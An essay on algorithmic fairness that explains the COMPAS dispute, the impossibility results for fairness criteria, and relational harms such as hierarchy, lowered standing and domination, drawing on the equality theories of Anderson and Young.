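# Relational harms of algorithmic decision systems: hierarchy, power and social context

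## Formal fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Courts, employers, lenders, welfare agencies and hospitals use algorithms to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who gets an interview or a loan, and who gets extra care. The algorithm usually produces only a number. A *decision system* includes the algorithm and the people, rules and institution that turn this number into an outcome for someone. Research on the fairness of these systems has mostly used *formal fairness criteria*, mathematical conditions on an algorithm's predictions or decisions, such as equal error rates across racial groups.

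Critics from philosophy and law object that a system can meet such a condition and still cause another kind of harm. It can help maintain a *social hierarchy*, a durable ranking of groups in which some people treat others as inferior or subordinate, or it can put people under the power of officials who are not accountable to anyone for how they use a score. Both are examples of *relational harm*, which a decision system causes when it rests on, reinforces or creates unequal relations between people. This criticism is hard to judge without knowing what the formal criteria require. Much of the argument about those criteria grew out of the use of algorithms in pretrial detention in the United States.

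### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial, perhaps under conditions, or stays in jail. In many American courts the judge sees a risk score first. One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, its developers started from 1.5 million past cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the records had gaps or the defendant had been in jail. Jailed defendants cannot skip court or commit crimes in the street, so their cases provide no data on what would have happened after release. Later tests of such tools have the same gap. Zhang notes in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most studies of accuracy look only at defendants whom a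 judge released.

The developers analysed the usable cases and picked the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The factors include age at arrest, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. A charge already pending at the time of arrest counts towards all three outcomes. The developers set the weights using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome. They then rounded the results to make scoring easier (Stanford Law School, 2019). For each new defendant, staff look up the nine factors, and software adds the points and converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests to scales from 1 to 6.

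The assessment produces a score but does not recommend release or detention. Local officials write a policy that links scores to suggested conditions of release, the software prints the suggestion next to the score, and the judge decides whether to follow it.

Once the later records of the scored people come in, anyone can check how the tool did. Pick a cutoff and call everybody above it "high risk". Write Y = 1 for a person who has the predicted outcome and Y = 0 for a person who does not. Four quantities then matter within each group:

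- The base rate, p = P(Y = 1), is the share of the group that has the outcome.
- The false positive rate, FPR = P(high risk | Y = 0), is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome.
- The false negative rate, FNR = P(low risk | Y = 1), is the share missed among people who do.
- The positive predictive value, PPV = P(Y = 1 | high risk), is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome.

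The COMPAS dispute depends on the difference between the false positive rate and 1 − PPV, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged. It is easy to use the wrong denominator and confuse the two. Both Zhang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* define the false positive rate roughly as 1 − PPV.

### What ProPublica and Northpointe each showed

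COMPAS is a commercial risk tool from Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire and does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used it mainly for pretrial release decisions.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 to court records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist (a person who reoffends), and treated scores of 5 and above as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45 percent), and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23 percent). Among reoffenders, 48 percent of white defendants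 and 28 percent of Black defendants had received a low score.

ProPublica had found a violation of *separation*, the criterion that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. For groups a and b:

P(high risk | Y = y, a) = P(high risk | Y = y, b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The appeal of equal error rates is that people who go on to behave in the same way should get the same treatment. A Black defendant who does not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of a high risk score than a white defendant who also does not reoffend.

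Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. The company pointed to the people with high scores and asked how many of them reoffended. On ProPublica's own figures the answer was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues defended the tool on similar grounds, by checking whether each score went with the same rate of reoffending in both groups. These are versions of *sufficiency*, the criterion that a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in every group:

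P(Y = 1 | score = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, b), for every s.

Sufficiency draws on the idea that people who pose the same risk should get the same treatment. It also matters in practice because if a score of 7 indicated a different risk for Black defendants than for white defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the score differently by race.

Each side was right about its own criterion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the Broward data and found that COMPAS approximately satisfied the tests its defenders preferred but failed on both error rates. A large gap remained when the cutoff was raised to 7, which addresses some critics' objection that ProPublica's cutoff was too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the maxim of treating like cases alike does not settle the dispute, because one side counts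 people as alike when they have the same score and the other when they have the same outcome.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important data-processing mistake in the files on reoffending within two years. COMPAS is also only approximately "sufficient" at this cutoff, since ProPublica's counts imply that 35 percent of low-scored Black defendants reoffended, against 29 percent of low-scored white defendants. Every figure here measures arrests, and Chouldechova cites federal statistics in which police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people counted as non-reoffenders therefore did reoffend, and the comparison could mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. None of this affects the conflict between the two criteria, which follows from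 arithmetic.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy both

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is Np, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, then divide by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend. The result is Chouldechova's identity:

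FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the last two terms are the same for both groups and only the first term differs. Their false positive rates must therefore differ.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Half of group A and a quarter of group B reoffend. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both groups.

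| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |

A law-abiding member of group A is three times as likely to get a high-risk label as a law-abiding member of group B. This can happen even if the tool has no information about anyone's group and nobody has set a harsher standard for A.

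The example is less strict than full sufficiency because it equalizes only the meaning of the high label. A low label still means a 40 percent chance of reoffending in group A and 13.3 percent in group B. If the designers change the tool so that "high" means 60 percent and "low" means 20 percent in both groups, it must flag 750 people in A and 125 in B. The false positive rates become 60 percent in A and 6.7 percent in B, and the false negative rates 10 percent and 70 percent, so both kinds of error now work against group A. ProPublica found the same pattern in Broward County, where the base rates were closer, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

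If both groups instead have a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 40 percent, separation holds. But the tool now flags 450 people in group B, of whom only 150 reoffend, so people labelled high-risk have a 33 percent chance of reoffending in group B and a 60 percent chance in the other group. A judge who treats the two labels alike is then detaining people in group B on much weaker evidence.

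The conflict disappears in two cases. When base rates are equal, the first term of the identity is the same for both groups. When prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and FNR is 0, so the false positive rate is zero in every group whatever the base rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan 2016) proved that these are the only two. Its theorem covers scores with many levels, and instead of equal error rates it requires that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. The paper also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all its conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. ProPublica found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were correct 61 percent of the time, which is far from perfect.

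The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of judges estimating risk by hand faces the same conflict. This affects how much blame algorithms deserve. A court that drops its risk tool for violating separation will not restore separation by returning to human judgement, and it may lose the ability to measure the violation.

At least one criterion must therefore be given up, and the choice depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged people a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag means 30 days in jail and no flag means none, people in group A of the table who do not reoffend serve 12 days on average, and those in group B serve 4.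 If the tool instead steers high scorers towards help, a flag may be a benefit. On the Broward figures, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while preserving predictive value would mean missing around 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, but Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, reads antidiscrimination law in the United States as generally barring this.

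### Criteria outside the dispute

Researchers have proposed many other criteria, and three of them come up often enough to need defining. *Statistical parity* requires that groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(favourable | a) = P(favourable | b).

Statistical parity appeals to people who think that each group has an equal claim to the good being distributed. The tool in the table fails it because it flags half of group A and a quarter of group B. Chouldechova finds parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions. Even there, parity alone is a weak guarantee, because a firm could satisfy it by hiring carefully from one group and choosing the least suitable applicants from the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists this practice among the evils a fairness criterion ought to prevent.

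Their own proposal, *individual fairness*, compares persons instead of group averages. Let M assign each person a probability of each outcome, let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y for the task at hand, and let D be the distance between their two sets of probabilities. The requirement is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

On one natural measure, if two defendants are 0.1 apart, their chances of detention may differ by at most ten percentage points. The moral idea is that similar people should get similar treatment, and it protects each person where a group average would not. That protection depends on the metric d, and somebody has to decide how similar it counts two defendants as being. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of the scheme. They suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

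Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to the same person in another group. Write A for the person's group, X for their other recorded traits, U for unrecorded background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′, where Ŷ depends on U as well. The attraction is plain: nobody's prospects should turn on their race. Changing A in the formula also changes whatever A causes, which is why simply deleting race from the data does not satisfy the criterion.

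Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer who prices by colour alone overcharges them. In a simple linear model, using race together with colour removes the overcharge. The criterion would also make the clash between error rates and predictive value irrelevant, since the designer would have to stop predicting the raw outcome wherever group membership is a cause of it. However, it requires a full causal model of how race affects everything else in the data, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

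These criteria are all tests of a single decision point, which Green defines as the specific moment at which someone makes a decision about an individual. Checking separation or sufficiency requires only the scores, groups and outcomes, and checking statistical parity requires only the scores and groups. Individual fairness adds a metric, and counterfactual fairness adds a model of where the inputs came from, but both are still tests of one classifier at one moment. The base rates of 50 and 25 percent in the table are taken as given, and the calculation would be the same whatever had produced them and whatever happened to people because of a high score. Dwork and colleagues describe their approach as "local" for a related reason, and accept that locally fair procedures do not in general produce a just whole.

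## What counts as a relational harm

Green uses a flowchart to distinguish the harm that precedes a decision from the harm that follows it. The *relational harm* is the disparity between groups that arises when hierarchy leaves one group with more of a trait that decision-makers count against people. The *structural harm* is the damage done when a policy then penalises whoever has the trait. In pretrial detention, the relational harm is the gap in base rates of reoffending between Black and white defendants, which Green traces to past and present discrimination. The structural harm is jail, along with a higher chance of conviction and worse job prospects afterwards.

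The two harms affect the conflict between separation and sufficiency differently. If the disparity went away, base rates would be equal and even an imperfect algorithm could satisfy both criteria. If only the penalty went away, the criteria would still conflict, but the conflict would matter much less because no one would lose their freedom over a high score.

Oddly, this usage means that the relational harm exists before any algorithm runs. COMPAS, for example, did not create the gap in reoffending. Green is also not quite consistent about what the harm is. In the flowchart it is the disparity itself, but Green later writes that the disparity "reflects" a harm of racial hierarchy, which makes the disparity more like a symptom. The later version seems better, because a disparity is evidence about the relations between two groups only if a hierarchy produced it. Younger and older drivers,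 for instance, have different accident rates, though neither age group has subordinated the other.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, cite Green for the term but define it differently. They say relational harms arise when algorithms "fail to account for the power relations, social dynamics, and structural contexts" around a decision. They study bottlenecks, the narrow points that people must pass through to reach jobs, housing or education, and ask what makes one legitimate. An algorithm has mathematical legitimacy if it is accurate for the problem as its designers posed it. It has social legitimacy if there is a good reason to pose the problem that way and to restrict people's opportunities on that basis. They treat relational harm as a defect of social legitimacy. One of their examples is a tool that predicts rearrest without accounting for biased policing.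 Another is a hiring tool trained on a company's past hires, which may therefore undervalue what underrepresented applicants would bring.

The two definitions can classify the same court differently. If officials know exactly why base rates differ by race, explain it in their written policy, and still detain people based on their scores, Green would find a relational harm. Unless "account for" means "correct for", it is hard to see one under Jain and colleagues' wording, because the officials overlooked nothing.

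This suggests that a failure to account for context is usually a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. A tool that ignores every social fact about its subjects harms nobody if it is never used. Paying attention to context does not always prevent harm, either. An employer who studied local power relations closely could exploit them, for instance by offering the lowest wages to applicants with no other job options.

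*Not all biases are bad*, an article on machine learning in radiology, is an exception. It argues that biases can be relationally unjust when those in charge dismiss people's concerns about an algorithm or its results.

In such a case, the refusal to listen itself treats someone as not worth answering. The people who run the system are responsible for that refusal, since an algorithm cannot slight anyone by lacking a variable.

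It is clearer to locate the harm in the unequal relation and to treat neglect of context as one cause of it. A decision system can be involved in unequal relations in three ways, which often occur together. It can rest on disparities that hierarchy created, lower a group's standing, or place people under unaccountable power.

### Three complaints against one hiring system

Suppose a firm uses software to mark an aptitude test and hires trainee technicians based on their marks. Applicants from groups A and B have the same spread of marks, and applicants with the same mark are equally likely to do the job well, whichever group they belong to. The chance of an offer rises gradually with the mark, and group membership has no effect on anyone's mark.

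This system meets every formal criterion defined so far. Separation, sufficiency and statistical parity hold because marks, offers and later performance follow the same pattern in both groups. Individual fairness holds if the distance between two applicants is defined as the gap between their marks, suitably scaled. Counterfactual fairness holds because changing a person's group would not change their mark, and so would not change their chance of an offer.

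In a version of this example with some history, the region has 10,000 adults in each group, but for decades landlords in the town refused to rent to group B. The firm is in the town and no bus goes there, so few members of B can get to work.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults in the region | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Applicants who would do the job well | 500 | 50 |
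| Offers | 500 | 50 |
| Offers to people who would do the job well | 400 | 40 |

Half the applicants in each group get an offer. The false positive and false negative rates are both 20 percent in each group, and 80 percent of the people with offers would do well. Yet an adult in group A is ten times as likely to get one of these jobs as an adult in group B. The system builds on a disparity that hierarchy created, and it extends the old exclusion from housing to wages. An auditor who measured statistical parity among all adults in the region would find the gap, but the software scored only the people who applied.

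The example had to be built carefully, because in the cases that concern Green, hierarchy has changed the predicted trait itself, so any accurate test fails statistical parity. If half of A's applicants and a quarter of B's would do the job well, even a flawless test leads to offers at those rates. A parity check will therefore often detect this kind of relational harm, but it cannot show whether hierarchy caused the gap. It is also debatable whether the firm has wronged anyone, since the landlords excluded people and the firm only hires from those who apply. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman says that someone compounds injustice when they use the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to make its victim worse off. Her idea is one attempt to explain when a later decision-maker shares the blame.

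A variant of the example illustrates the complaint about standing. It leaves out the housing history, and both groups apply in equal numbers, but the software asks every applicant from group B, and nobody from group A, for a character reference. Everyone in B can easily provide one, and it doesn't affect anyone's chances. The software still meets all the criteria, because they concern predictions and decisions, which haven't changed. But the firm has signalled that people from group B need somebody to vouch for their honesty. An ordinary rule against treating groups differently would prohibit this, so the example shows a limit of criteria applied to predictions, not of all formal rules.

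Finally, suppose the firm no longer demands references and treats all applicants alike. It is the only employer of technicians in the area. It gives no reasons and hears no appeals, and the personnel manager can overrule any result or raise the pass mark at any time. The manager has never done so, and every year's data pass every test. But each applicant's livelihood still depends on the manager's goodwill. Philosophers call this *domination*, which means being subject to another's unaccountable power, even when that power is not used.

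Domination does not require a ranking of groups, since applicants from A and B are in the same position here. Green's flowchart does not include domination, but a footnote in the same article comes close to discussing it. There, Green distinguishes social hierarchies from authority inside organisations, which he accepts as useful as long as people lower down can take part in decisions and hold officeholders to account.

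An applicant who learns of the manager's power has a reason to object to it before the manager has used it, whether we call the arrangement a harm or a wrong. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harms as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's deployment. By that definition, an unused power doesn't harm an applicant who never hears of it. One could answer that domination sets back a person's interest in security whether or not they notice, or one could accept the definition and call the domination a wrong instead.

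### How it differs from other algorithmic harms

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types. Two are less relevant here: quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some groups, and societal harms, which include misinformation and environmental damage. The other three overlap with relational harm. The lack of a separate "relational harm" category is weak evidence against the concept, because the review's search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" but not "relational harm".

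*Allocative harms* occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups. In the housing example, the missing jobs are an allocative harm, but the request for references is not, since it withholds nothing. Even when allocative and relational harms occur together, compensation can remedy the first without remedying the second. If the government paid every adult in group B the wages they had missed, the material loss would be gone, but the group would still be shut out of the town and its workplaces.

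*Representational harms* are harder to separate from lowered standing. In Shelby and colleagues' account, they occur when systems reinforce the subordination of social groups, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) goes further by making the entrenchment of harmful social hierarchies part of the definition, at least for systems that generate language. Under that definition, lowering a group's standing would nearly always count as a representational harm. In practice, the two differ in how they occur. A representational harm comes from what a system depicts and doesn't require a decision about anyone. For example, Shelby and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest". A decision system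 can lower people's standing through its procedure alone, as the request for references does, without depicting them.

The term most similar to "relational harms" is *interpersonal harms*, which Shelby and colleagues use for cases where algorithmic systems adversely shape relations between people or communities, including relations with institutions. One subtype, loss of agency, is close to unaccountable power, since they say it gets worse when people have too little ability to contest a decision. But the category also includes a man who uses a car's app to track a former partner, and a woman who keeps getting advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. These are serious harms, but neither involves an institution judging someone.

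Researchers now use these types to classify measurements. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) counted 198 measures related to allocative harm and 104 related to representational harm. Some of the latter are labelled as measures of the reinforcement of social hierarchies, but they measure a distribution by checking who receives disproportionate errors or benefits. They would not detect what is wrong with the request for references or the manager's unused power.

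### Other uses of "relational"

Several writers on algorithms use "relational" in a different sense. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues for a *relational ethics*, more an approach to knowledge and ethics than a name for a harm. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) lists among its tenets putting understanding before prediction and refusing to treat bias as a deviation from some "correct" description. St. Johns, in *Against Relationality*, summarises its target as a rationalist tradition that presents itself as neutral while its tools harm marginalised people. Birhane also holds that precise prediction of complex human behaviour is impossible in principle. Someone can object to the three hiring arrangements without believing that, since the aptitude test in the example predicts fairly well and the complaints are about other things.

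*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) applies the term "relational" to data. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen imagines Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past and posts photographs of his tattoos online, tagged as gang-related, to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains recognition software on the pictures, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Consent and contract can govern Adam's vertical relation with the company, but Adam's consent does not protect Ben, with whom he has a horizontal relation.

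Relations of this kind are not bad in themselves. They also produce much of the social value of data, and even a perfectly just employer would create them whenever it used the records of past employees to judge new applicants. Viljoen thinks turning personal information into a commodity becomes wrong when it "materializes unjust social relations". It is this injustice, not the horizontal link alone, that brings the theory close to relational harm.

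Statisticians use "relation" more neutrally, to mean a connection in the data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the word "structural" to any setting where relationships among entities are central to outcomes, such as networks, rankings and pairwise comparisons. These relationships can matter for hierarchy, since a system that recommends contacts may push people at the edge of a network further out. But a chart of friendships is relational data even if all the friends are equals, and Ferrara's "structural" is unrelated to Green's structural harm.

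### Whether the term is too broad

The term "relational harm" has so many uses that a critic could fairly call it too broad to be useful. Shelby and colleagues describe harm in general as a "relational outcome" of design decisions, norms and power, and by that definition every harm is relational. But Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, use the exact phrase "relational harms" to mean the damage that emotionally responsive AI can do to human relationships, for instance when a user becomes attached to a chatbot and loses patience with friends.

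The term "relational harm" could become as vague as "bias". *Five views on the foundations of data science* suggests that "bias" may have become the most useless word in the field, because its meanings range from harmless statistical patterns to racism. *Back to the Communities* (2025) adds that a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can hide how bad the consequences are and who suffers them. An auditor told only that a hiring system causes relational harm does not know whether to investigate the local housing market, the application form or the appeals procedure.

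This objection is also political. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, which argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias, describes a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which earlier discrimination has made worse for the minority. Some people will call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others will call it biased. Anyone who defines "harm" to include the egalitarian answer is using a definition to settle a real disagreement.

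The best reply is that anyone who alleges relational harm should say who stands in an unequal relation to whom, what is unequal about it, and what the decision system contributes. The firm could then contest each complaint on the facts, for example by showing that group B's low application numbers have nothing to do with past discrimination, that it asks everyone for references, or that an independent panel can overrule the manager. Stated this way, the concept also excludes a good deal. A test that makes random mistakes equally often for everyone, with a quick and effective appeal, may wrongly deny some people a job, but it does not make anyone an inferior. The remaining cases concern how people stand towards one another and not only how much each of them has, a contrast central to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of equality.

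Being specific changes the disagreement about the bank but does not resolve it. The bank can accept that its system rests on disparities created by hierarchy and still deny that it does wrong by lending on accurate predictions. The disagreement is then about what the bank owes to people whom others have wronged. Resting on hierarchy is therefore the most contestable of the three senses. A demeaning request or an unaccountable manager directly gives applicants a complaint against the firm, whereas an inherited disparity does so only if there is some further reason why the firm, and not just the landlords, should have to correct it.

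## Equality as a relation between people

Elizabeth Anderson's theory of equality began as an attack on *luck egalitarianism*, some version of which many political philosophers held by the late 1990s. Richard Arneson describes the aim of luck egalitarianism in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) as removing, so far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. A luck egalitarian would compensate someone for being blind from birth (*brute luck*) but not for losing money on a bet (*option luck*). The view is a form of *distributive equality*, because it treats equality as a matter of how much each person has. Anderson argues instead in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) for *relational equality*, the view that equality concerns people standing as equals, without domination or inferior status.

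### The argument against luck egalitarianism

Anderson's argument has four premises:

1. A theory of equality must express equal respect and concern for every citizen.
2. Luck egalitarianism shows too little concern for people whose own choices led to their misfortune.
3. It disrespects the people it does help, because it helps them on the ground that they are inferior to others.
4. To separate luck from choice, the state has to make demeaning and intrusive judgements about how people live.

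If these claims are all true, luck egalitarianism fails to meet the demand for equal respect and concern, which its own supporters accept. That demand comes from Ronald Dworkin, whom Anderson counts among the luck egalitarians.

Anderson supports the charge of too little concern with a series of cases. An uninsured driver makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and ends up on a respirator. On the strictest version of the theory, Eric Rakowski's, the driver has no claim of justice to further treatment. Neither does a firefighter who is hurt at work, because firefighters choose a dangerous job. The theory also implies that parents, mostly women, who give up wages to look after children have chosen their poverty. Most luck egalitarians avoid these results by making insurance compulsory, but they justify it on the grounds that people need protection from their own bad choices. Anderson doubts that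 citizens could accept this reason and keep their self-respect.

To show how compensation can disrespect the people who receive it, Anderson imagines the letters that a "State Equality Board" might enclose with its cheques. The board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's, and tells untalented people that they have little to offer. Anderson thinks keeping the letters secret would not remove the insult, because it lies in the board's reasons for paying.

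Anderson supports the charge of intrusion with cases like that of a soldier who took up smoking in the army and later develops lung cancer. Before paying for his treatment, officials would have to decide whether he should have resisted more, given the stress of combat and the pressure from his comrades. Applicants would also have an incentive to present themselves as helpless. A welfare office could now automate such judgements by scoring applicants on how far they caused their own hardship, but making the score more accurate would not answer Anderson's complaint.

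These objections are not equally strong. Anderson concedes that no single case counts against every version of the theory, and the injured driver is mainly a problem for Rakowski. Arneson prefers a view on which helping people matters more the worse off they are, with an adjustment for responsibility. On that view, the driver would have a weaker claim to help but would still have one. A luck egalitarian can also reject what the letters say. Someone may deserve compensation because employers undervalue their skills, and this doesn't imply that they are worth less as a person. Intrusive judgement is harder to avoid, since any theory that adjusts help for responsibility needs somebody to assess how responsible people are.

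### What democratic equality guarantees

Anderson's alternative is *democratic equality*. It aims to end oppression, meaning relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, marginalise, demean or attack others. It also aims to create a community in which people relate as equals. Two people relate as equals when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct by principles the other could accept, and both take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other. Distribution still matters, because very poor people often live at the mercy of others.

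Anderson argues that citizens owe one another the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function in three roles. She takes the idea of *capabilities* from the economist Amartya Sen, who uses the term for what a person is really able to do or be, given their body, their resources and the society around them. As human beings, people need food, shelter, medical care, knowledge of their options, and freedom of thought and movement. As participants in cooperative production, they need education, a free choice of occupation, fair value for their labour and recognition of what they contribute. As citizens, they need political rights, access to streets, shops, buses and the post, and the ability to appear in public without shame.

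Relational equality usually guarantees people enough to stand as equals, rather than equal amounts, although everyone does get one vote. In the United States, for example, standing as an equal requires literacy in English but not a doctorate. The guarantee is of access to what people need, so the state can expect those who are able to work to earn it. It lasts for life, so people do not lose it by making a bad gamble. It excludes many abilities, such as playing cards well, because lacking them does not make anyone oppressed.

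Luck egalitarians and Anderson would often give a wheelchair to the same person, but for different reasons. Luck egalitarians would give it to make up for a worse life, while Anderson would give it because an equal citizen has to be able to get around.

Anderson treats firms as part of civil society. In the earlier hiring example, the members of group B whom landlords kept out of the town therefore have a complaint about their lack of access to the firm's jobs, but their complaint is against their fellow citizens collectively. The theory supports a bus route and fair housing more directly than it supports a special duty on the firm.

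Anderson's view also makes some pretrial detention harder to justify. She holds that only just punishment for crimes and defence against violence can justify oppressive treatment. A defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted of the charge, so detention cannot be justified as punishment for it. If the exceptions are that narrow, a court could jail someone for a high risk of violence but would struggle to justify doing so for a high risk of missing a court date.

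### Young on distribution and oppression

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young had made a broader case in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She has two objections to what she calls the *distributive paradigm*, the habit of treating social justice as nothing more than the proper distribution of benefits and burdens.

One of Young's objections to treating justice as distribution is that it directs attention to income, goods and jobs, and takes for granted the institutions that determine who gets them. She draws her examples from real disputes. Residents of a Massachusetts town objected to a hazardous waste plant because state law gave them no power to refuse it. Workers in Ohio, facing the closure of a major employer, snickered at talk of compensation because they objected that a private company could decide the town's future alone. Clerical workers objected to typing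 numbers all day at monitored speeds, and Young thinks they would have objected even at a salary of $30,000.

Young's other objection is to widening the paradigm to include the distribution of power, opportunity and self-respect. She thinks this misdescribes them as static things, when they depend on what people do to and with one another. She still considers distribution important, and says that providing basic goods to people in severe deprivation must come first.

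Instead of distribution, Young starts from domination and oppression. *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprinted chapter of the book, argues that no one definition fits every oppressed group, and offers five categories. A group counts as oppressed if it suffers at least one of them:

- *Exploitation* is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another.
- *Marginalisation* happens to people whom the system of labour cannot or will not use.
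- *Powerlessness* is the position of people who must take orders and rarely have the right to give them.
- *Cultural imperialism*, as Swinburne University's *Un-masking the five faces of oppression* (2015) summarises it, is a ruling group's establishment of its own practices as the norm.
- *Violence* includes the threat of harm to a group's bodies or property as a means of control.

Anderson's version of this list replaces powerlessness and violence with domination and status hierarchy. These are close to the last two complaints about the hiring firm, that its manager is unaccountable and that it demands character references from one group.

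Young's account of marginalisation applies most directly to welfare. People who depend on an agency for support come under the authority of officials who can invade their privacy and who claim to know what they need. Higher payments would not change that. Young adds that many old people have enough money to live comfortably but are still marginal because they have no recognised part in common activities.

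### Sandy and structural injustice

*Structural injustice* is Young's term for group disadvantage that ordinary social processes produce, often with no single wrongdoer. Unlike Green's "structural harm", it does not come from a particular policy. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) explains structural injustice through an invented case.

Sandy is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat near work, but the few available cost too much. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes away by car, and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy cannot pay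 it, and she and her children face homelessness.

Nobody in the story singles Sandy out, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. The housing shortage comes from many people following accepted rules: buyers who want houses in the suburbs, planners who zone for them, lenders, and landlords who want security. Past decisions about where to put roads and rail lines also limit what any of them can do now. Young proposes a shared political responsibility in place of blame.

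In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim separate two parts of the theory, an explanation of how a social structure produces an outcome and a theory of justice that identifies what is wrong with that outcome. The explanation alone cannot settle whether Sandy's trouble is unjust or only sad. Young says it is unjust because, unlike a lightning strike, it is socially caused and predictable.

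Luck egalitarians could agree that Sandy suffers an injustice, since she is not at fault. Young admits in a footnote that her own grounds partly resemble theirs. So the case alone does not favour a relational theory over a distributive one. The two theories differ more clearly over remedies. Paying Sandy's deposit would house her, but the next tenant would face the same rents, bus routes and deposit rule.

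### Disadvantage and difference in law

Two American legal scholars applied similar ideas to discrimination law. Catharine MacKinnon objects to the rule that equality means treating likes alike, because a group made different by hierarchy can never show that it is alike. In 1974 the United States Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance scheme that excluded normal pregnancy, reasoning that the scheme divided people into pregnant women and everybody else, and that the second group included women. MacKinnon's test is whether a practice helps keep a historically disadvantaged group subordinate, so it does not require comparison with a man in the same situation as a pregnant woman.

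This test would also distinguish the firm's burden on group B from an identical burden on a group with no history of subordination. The formal criteria from the first section cannot, because they are symmetrical between groups. But someone has to make a historical and political judgement before applying the test.

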